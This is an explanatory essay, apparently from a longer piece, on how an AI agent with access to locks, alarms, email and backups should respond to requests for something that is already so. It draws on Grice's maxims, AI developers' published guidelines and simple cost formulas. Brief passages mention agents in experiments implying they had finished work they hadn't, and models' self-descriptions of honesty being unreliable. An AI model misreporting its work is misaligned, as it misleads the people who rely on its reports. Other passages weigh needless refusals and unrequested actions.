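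Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that agents learn to act because most of their training tasks require a change. If every training task starts with the goal unmet (s₀ ≠ g), doing nothing never earns a reward. Adding tasks where the goal is already met (s₀ = g) would help only partly if the grader checked just the end state, because a harmless repetition would earn as much as doing nothing. The agent would have no reason to prefer doing nothing unless the grader also counted its actions. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that the usual evaluation measures also reward agents for going ahead and may penalise them for stopping to ask.

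Wu and colleagues reduced this behaviour by training four models to compare a switch's current position with the requested one, using examples in which half the switches needed pressing and half did not. Needless presses fell from 30.7–64.1% to 2.5–3.7%. The models became slightly more likely to leave a switch alone when it needed pressing, with the rate rising from 1.3–3.3% to 4.2–5.5%. These results do not prove that training only on tasks that need a change caused the problem. To test that, researchers could train one copy of a model only on such tasks and another on a mixture of tasks that do and do not need a change, then ask both to turn on a lamp that is already on.

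## When an AI agent should act, decline or report

Nadia owns a small furniture workshop and has an AI agent that can work the locks and the alarm, send email and run jobs on the company's computers. One evening she tells it to lock the stockroom, which is already locked. What the agent should do depends mostly on why she asked.

She probably only needs her stock to be behind a locked door. She doesn't care who locked it, so the agent can leave the lock alone.

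But if a locksmith fitted the lock that afternoon, and she is standing beside it to see whether the bolt moves, she wants the door to go from unlocked to locked, so the agent should unlock it and lock it again.

Sometimes people want the agent to do the work even if someone else has already done it. This is unusual with locks but common with work that benefits from a second look. If Nadia says "Check the quote for the school" and her partner Ben checked it yesterday, she may still want a check by somebody who hasn't seen it before. In that case, telling her that Ben has already checked it wouldn't help.

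She may also want assurance. Suppose she is in bed at eleven and can't remember whether anyone locked up. If the agent checks that the stockroom is locked but doesn't tell her, she is as worried as before. She gave an order, but she needs a report, and the report is useful only if the agent has just looked.

The circumstances often show which of these she wants. The word "again" suggests she wants an event, and a late hour suggests she is worried. Without such a clue, the agent should assume she wants the state, leave the lock alone and tell her so. If the agent has guessed wrong, she will know at once and can explain what she meant.

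### Why "Done" misleads

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that people in a conversation expect each other to contribute whatever the purpose of the exchange requires at that point. He called this the cooperative principle and divided it into maxims. Speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), give as much information as the purpose requires but no more (quantity), be relevant and be clear.

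Hearers assume that speakers are following these maxims, so they often conclude more than the words state. Grice called such a conclusion an implicature. In one of his examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by says "There is a garage round the corner." Mentioning a closed garage would be unhelpful, so the driver concludes that it is probably open, although the passer-by hasn't said so.

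"Done" works in much the same way. If it means only that the stockroom is locked, it is true. But an agent that found the door already locked could have said so in a few words, and Nadia would have expected it to. So she concludes that the door was unlocked until a moment ago.

If an agent is asked to lock something that is already locked, replying "I've locked it" is worse than replying "Done", because it states outright that the agent did the locking, while "Done" only implies it. Grice's observation that speakers can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves helps to distinguish the two. "Done. Actually, it was already locked" is slightly odd but consistent, whereas "I've just locked it, and it was locked all along" is a contradiction.

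The false impression is about the past, so Nadia can't discover it by looking at the door. If she goes to the stockroom, she will find it locked, which will seem to confirm what the agent told her. She may still decide that Ben forgot to lock up, and complain to him.

Silence can create the same impression if the agent normally speaks only when something has gone wrong, because Nadia will take it to mean that the agent locked the door. If the agent normally confirms each job, she will wonder whether it heard her.

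Grice thought that similar expectations apply to practical help. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Sending a second invoice when the customer needs only one is like handing over too many screws.

"It's already locked" avoids these problems if the agent knows it is true. If the agent sent the lock command without first checking the lock, it can say only "It's locked now."

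### What developers have published

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and honesty. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. A request for something that is already so is often such a situation, because the person giving the instruction didn't expect it.

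Honesty is fairly easy to apply. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An agent that says "I've locked it" when it was already locked is untruthful about what it did. An agent that says "It's already locked" when its last reading is six hours old conceals its uncertainty.

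Faithfulness to intent is harder to apply. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that warns of two opposite faults. A model that follows instructions only literally will fail people in cases they did not anticipate, but a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. An agent that sends a second invoice because it was told "Send the invoice" may commit the first fault. An agent that decides a second invoice is unnecessary and says nothing commits the second fault. An agent that holds the invoice back and tells Nadia why avoids both, because she can still decide whether to send it.

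The previous year's version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) has more detailed advice on side effects. Models should keep each action proportionate to its objective and prefer actions that are easy to reverse. Even generating text counts as a side effect, because it can use the user's time and money. If the objective has already been met, very little action is proportionate. According to Mowshowitz, the new version lets users override the principle on side effects, so Nadia can order another backup even if the agent considers it wasteful.

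The 2025 version also shows how easily guidance can miss this case. It says models should typically ignore an instruction they suspect is mistaken, but be explicit about one they cannot fulfil. Nadia's command fits neither description well. Her mistake is about the door, whereas OpenAI's examples of mistakes are slips in the message, such as leaving out "not". The agent is also able to operate the lock. If it treated the command as mistaken, it might say nothing, but if it treated the command as one it couldn't fulfil, it would have to speak up. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an August update clarified how models should handle false premises, and a false premise is probably a better description of what is wrong with Nadia's command.

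Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, leads to much the same answer. Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to be honest about what it did and didn't do. It also rules out deliberately creating a false impression with a technically true statement, which would include saying "Done" when the agent knows the door was already locked. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as rules of action and Anthropic's as more concerned with character and virtue, but the difference hardly matters for Nadia's stockroom.

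None of these passages mentions a request to bring about what is already so. They give good reasons not to say "I've locked it" when it was already locked, but they don't settle when a report is worth the interruption or when the agent should repeat the action. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A request to send an invoice that went out yesterday would be a useful example, because either sending it again or not sending it can be wrong.

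### Five possible responses

Suppose Nadia says "Send Mr Patel the invoice", and the agent finds that it went out yesterday. She may have forgotten that, or she may want to send a second copy because he has lost the first.

| Response | If she forgot | If she wants a second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing and send nothing | She thinks it went out today | Mr Patel still has no copy |
| Send nothing and report | She learns that it went out yesterday | She asks for another after a short delay |
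| Send it again | Mr Patel may pay twice | She gets what she wanted |
| Ask before doing anything | She has to answer a question | She gets what she wanted once she answers |
| Decline | She may think something is wrong | She has to work out why and rephrase |

Reporting without sending anything works reasonably well in both columns. "That went out yesterday at ten past four, so I haven't sent another" works like a question, but Nadia needs to reply only if she wants something else. Asking is better if the agent cannot continue without an answer, or if a short delay would matter. For example, if Mr Patel's accounts department closes in ten minutes, the agent should ask in a way that Nadia will notice.

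### When a report is worth sending

Whether to report or stay silent depends on the chance that the speaker is mistaken about something that matters, the loss if nobody corrects the mistake, and the cost of a message. Call these q, L and c. Reporting is better than silence when:

q × L > c

Suppose, to use invented figures, that there is a 5% chance Nadia thinks the stockroom was unlocked and will act on that belief. She and Ben would then spend an hour checking the stock, which would cost the workshop £60. Reading one more sentence would take a few seconds of her time, worth about 5p. The expected benefit of a report is 5% of £60, or £3, which is sixty times its cost. A report would still be worth sending if the chance of a costly mistake were one in a thousand.

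For a lamp in the corridor, however, the agent should keep quiet. If Nadia wrongly thinks that somebody left it off, the mistake might cost her 20p, and 5% of that is 1p, which is less than the 5p cost of a message.

The formula assumes that Nadia reads the report. If she reads only some reports, the expected benefit of each shrinks in proportion, and trivial messages can make her read fewer. Suppose a stream of messages about lamps reduces the share of stockroom reports she reads from 90% to 50%. Each stockroom report is worth £3 if she reads it, so its expected value falls by 40% of £3, or £1.20. The agent has to include this loss in the cost of the lamp messages, even though each takes only a few seconds to read.

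### When the reading may be out of date

An agent that says "It's already locked" may be relying on an old reading. Let s be the chance that the reading is now wrong, H the loss if the agent wrongly leaves things alone, and k the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when:

s × H > k

Suppose the stockroom has an old lock that reports its state only when someone turns the key. The agent can't operate the lock, so it can check only by sending Ben back to the workshop, which costs £15. The last reading is six hours old, and there is a 2% chance somebody has unlocked the door since. Leaving it unlocked overnight would cost £500 on average. The expected loss is 2% of £500, or £10, so it seems Ben can stay at home.

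But this leaves out the fact that Nadia has just told the agent to have the door locked, which may itself be evidence that it is open. Suppose she is still at the workshop and often walks past the stockroom. On evenings when the door is unlocked, there is a 30% chance that she notices and gives this command. On evenings when it is locked, there is a 3% chance that she gives it anyway. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the door is unlocked, given her command, is:

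(0.02 × 0.30) / (0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.03) ≈ 0.17

The expected loss is now 17% of £500, or about £85, so somebody should check. The agent can ask Nadia, who is nearby, to try the handle, which costs much less than sending Ben.

If she had given the command from home, with no way of knowing whether the door was locked, she would have been equally likely to give it either way, and the chance would have stayed at 2%. Žarnić argued that someone who doesn't know the starting state may have a duty to find out. How far the agent should go to do so depends on how much effort that takes and on what the speaker could have seen.

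The agent can often avoid the problem with a modern lock by sending the command anyway, as a smart-home hub can with a lamp. The response may show that the lock was already locked, which gives the agent a fresh reading to report.

### Six cases

If Nadia says "Close the door" and a sensor has just shown that the front door is closed, the agent should leave it alone and tell her, "The front door is already closed." Naming the door lets her reply that she meant the back one. If the agent said only "It's already closed", she might think the back door was closed.

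The report about the invoice should be specific for the same reason. With the number, the recipient and the time, Nadia can notice if the agent has found last month's invoice instead of this month's. The agent should take these details from the mail system's record, not from its own earlier message saying it had sent the invoice. Zhang and colleagues applied a similar rule in their experiments with project steps. They counted a step as finished only if there was a valid receipt for it, and ignored claims of completion in ordinary prose. If the record shows that the email bounced, Mr Patel never got the invoice, and the agent should look for the right address.

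"Run the backup" is different, because a backup made at two in the morning may not be what Nadia needs at nine. If she is about to install new accounting software, she wants a copy that includes this morning's orders, so the agent should run another backup. This usually does little harm, but some systems keep only the seven latest copies and delete the oldest to make room. If the oldest is the only copy from before a fault appeared, the agent should tell her before it starts. If no file has changed since two o'clock and the agent has confirmed that last night's copy opens, it need only report that the backup is up to date.

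Suppose Nadia arrives at seven the next morning and says "Turn off the alarm", but the burglar alarm is already off. This is the most important of the six reports, even though the alarm is in the state she wanted, because it should have been on all night. Either nobody set it or somebody has turned it off. The agent should tell her before she opens the door, and add anything useful from the log, such as that somebody used Ben's code at 3:12 a.m. Turning the alarm on and off again to obey her literally would add confusing entries to that log.

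The agent shouldn't call the police on its own initiative either, though it can offer to. In 2025, OpenAI instructed its models to pursue only goals that their instructions state or logically require. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user is having difficulties with a colleague. The assistant may suggest how to approach the colleague, but must never decide on its own to message them.

In a long task, an agent seldom needs to send a separate message about a step that is already done. Suppose the agent is moving the workshop's records to a new system in fourteen steps, and the sixth is to create a folder for each customer. If the folders already exist and are empty, it can carry on and mention them in its final summary. If they contain files that the seventh step would overwrite, it should stop and ask. Any other agents working on the move may also need to know at once that the folders exist,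 for the reasons Cohen and Levesque gave about joint goals.

Halfway through the move, Nadia might also mention a step that is already finished. The agent must then decide whether she wants it done again, and her wording usually makes this clear. Zhang and colleagues had three language-model raters judge 94 messages that mentioned a finished step without ordering a repeat. For 90 of them, a majority agreed that the user was only mentioning the step. An explicit order to repeat a step, such as one saying the earlier result had a problem, is easy to recognise. The program that interpreted requests in the experiments caught at least 99.2% of these orders and never mistook another message for one.

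The program had more trouble working out which step the user meant. When requests were reworded, it still chose correctly in about 97.6% of turns, which means roughly one mistake in a 44-turn project. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that such a program show which step it has identified, and ask if it can't identify one. For example, the reply "I created the customer folders on Monday" tells the user which step the program identified, unlike "Already done".

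"Become more honest" is the hardest of the six commands because no sensor measures honesty. Suppose Nadia says it to a model that describes itself as honest. Even if that description is accurate, the model still has something to do unless it could not be any more honest, because "more" means an increase, as "higher" does in "Make the heap higher".

A model cannot reliably establish that it is already honest. An honest model might reply "I'm already honest", but so might a dishonest one. If both are equally likely to say it, the reply should not change Nadia's opinion. The model's own assessment has a similar weakness, since whatever makes it give misleading answers may also distort how it describes itself. The model also has specific reasons to doubt its honesty. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI admits its released models do not yet fully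 behave as the Spec describes. In experiments, agents have also implied that they had finished work when they hadn't.

Replying "Done, I'm more honest now" would be no better, because telling a model to be more honest doesn't retrain it, and Nadia couldn't verify the claim. But the model can change how it answers. It can look back through the conversation, correct anything it stated too confidently, and from then on distinguish what it has checked from what it is assuming. Suppose it told her that morning that a varnish was safe for children's toys, without having read the safety data sheet. Admitting this would help her more than any statement about its character. If it finds nothing to correct, it can say so, add that it may have missed something, and ask which answer bothered her, since people who make this complaint usually have a particular answer in mind.

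### Arguments for silence, repetition and declining

Some designers would prefer the agent to say nothing when the required state already holds. Nadia asked for a locked door and has one. If the agent handles a hundred requests a day and finds thirty already satisfied, she will get thirty messages about requests that needed no action. She will soon stop reading them, and may then miss the one about the alarm. In 2025, OpenAI similarly warned that users may start confirming everything automatically if models ask them to confirm too many trivial actions.

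This is a good argument for sending fewer reports, but not for sending none. The agent can put the lamps in a daily summary and mention the alarm immediately. Silence saves little when Nadia is talking to the agent, because she expects some reply and "It's already locked" is hardly longer than "Done". It saves more when the requests come from another program, or from a nightly routine that nearly always finds everything in order, and then the agent can just keep a log. The agent should also stay quiet for users who ask it to, though they would presumably still want to know if somebody had turned off the alarm at three in the morning.

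Another view is that the agent should do what it was told. Nadia may know something that the agent doesn't, for example that Mr Patel has lost his invoice. The agent's record may also be wrong, and repeating a task needlessly is often less harmful than skipping one that still needs doing. An agent that always acts on an order is also easier to supervise than one that first considers whether the order makes sense.

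But the agent can't always follow the order literally. To lock a locked door, it would have to unlock it first, which Nadia didn't ask for and may not want at night. So this policy also requires the agent to interpret her words, though it was attractive mainly because it seemed to avoid that. The agent can follow "Send the invoice" literally by sending a second invoice, but it can't take that invoice back, whereas reporting first causes only a short delay. Reporting also doesn't override Nadia's judgment, since the agent tells her what it left undone and she can insist.

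An agent should repeat an action when doing so is harmless and the record is doubtful, as with a modern lock. It should also repeat the action for tests, for requests that include "again", and when Nadia repeats the order after hearing the report. In that last case, the agent has already told her what it knows, so it should act without arguing unless the action would do serious harm.

The argument for declining is that the instruction is faulty. Nadia is wrong about the door, and people who are wrong about one thing are often wrong about others. She may be thinking of another building or reading from last week's list. If the agent guesses what she meant, it may carry her mistake into later steps. Stopping makes her look again. Plain mkdir protects a scientist's earlier results in the same way, because it fails when the directory already exists.

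But stopping at a faulty step needlessly leaves the other steps undone if they don't depend on it. OpenAI told its models in 2025 that if they couldn't fulfil an instruction, they should say so and then attempt the rest, and refuse only if there was no way to proceed. A bare refusal also suggests that the door is still unlocked. If the agent adds that the door is already locked, it is giving Nadia a report, and saying that it also declines doesn't help her.

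An agent should decline when repeating the action would do serious harm or break a rule. Suppose the workshop paid its timber merchant £8,000 this morning, and Ben, who can approve payments of up to £1,000, tells the agent to pay the bill. The agent should first report that the payment has gone out. If Ben replies "Pay it anyway", the agent should decline, because he can't approve a second £8,000 payment. Fixed rules like this can work well. In simulated airline customer service, Zhang and colleagues used a program to block changes that broke the airline's policy, and the share of conversations with a wrongful change fell from 54% to 35%.

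But nobody could overrule their program when its record was wrong. The workshop's agent should therefore tell Ben that Nadia can approve the payment. She can check the bank statement and, if this morning's transfer failed, tell the agent to send it again.
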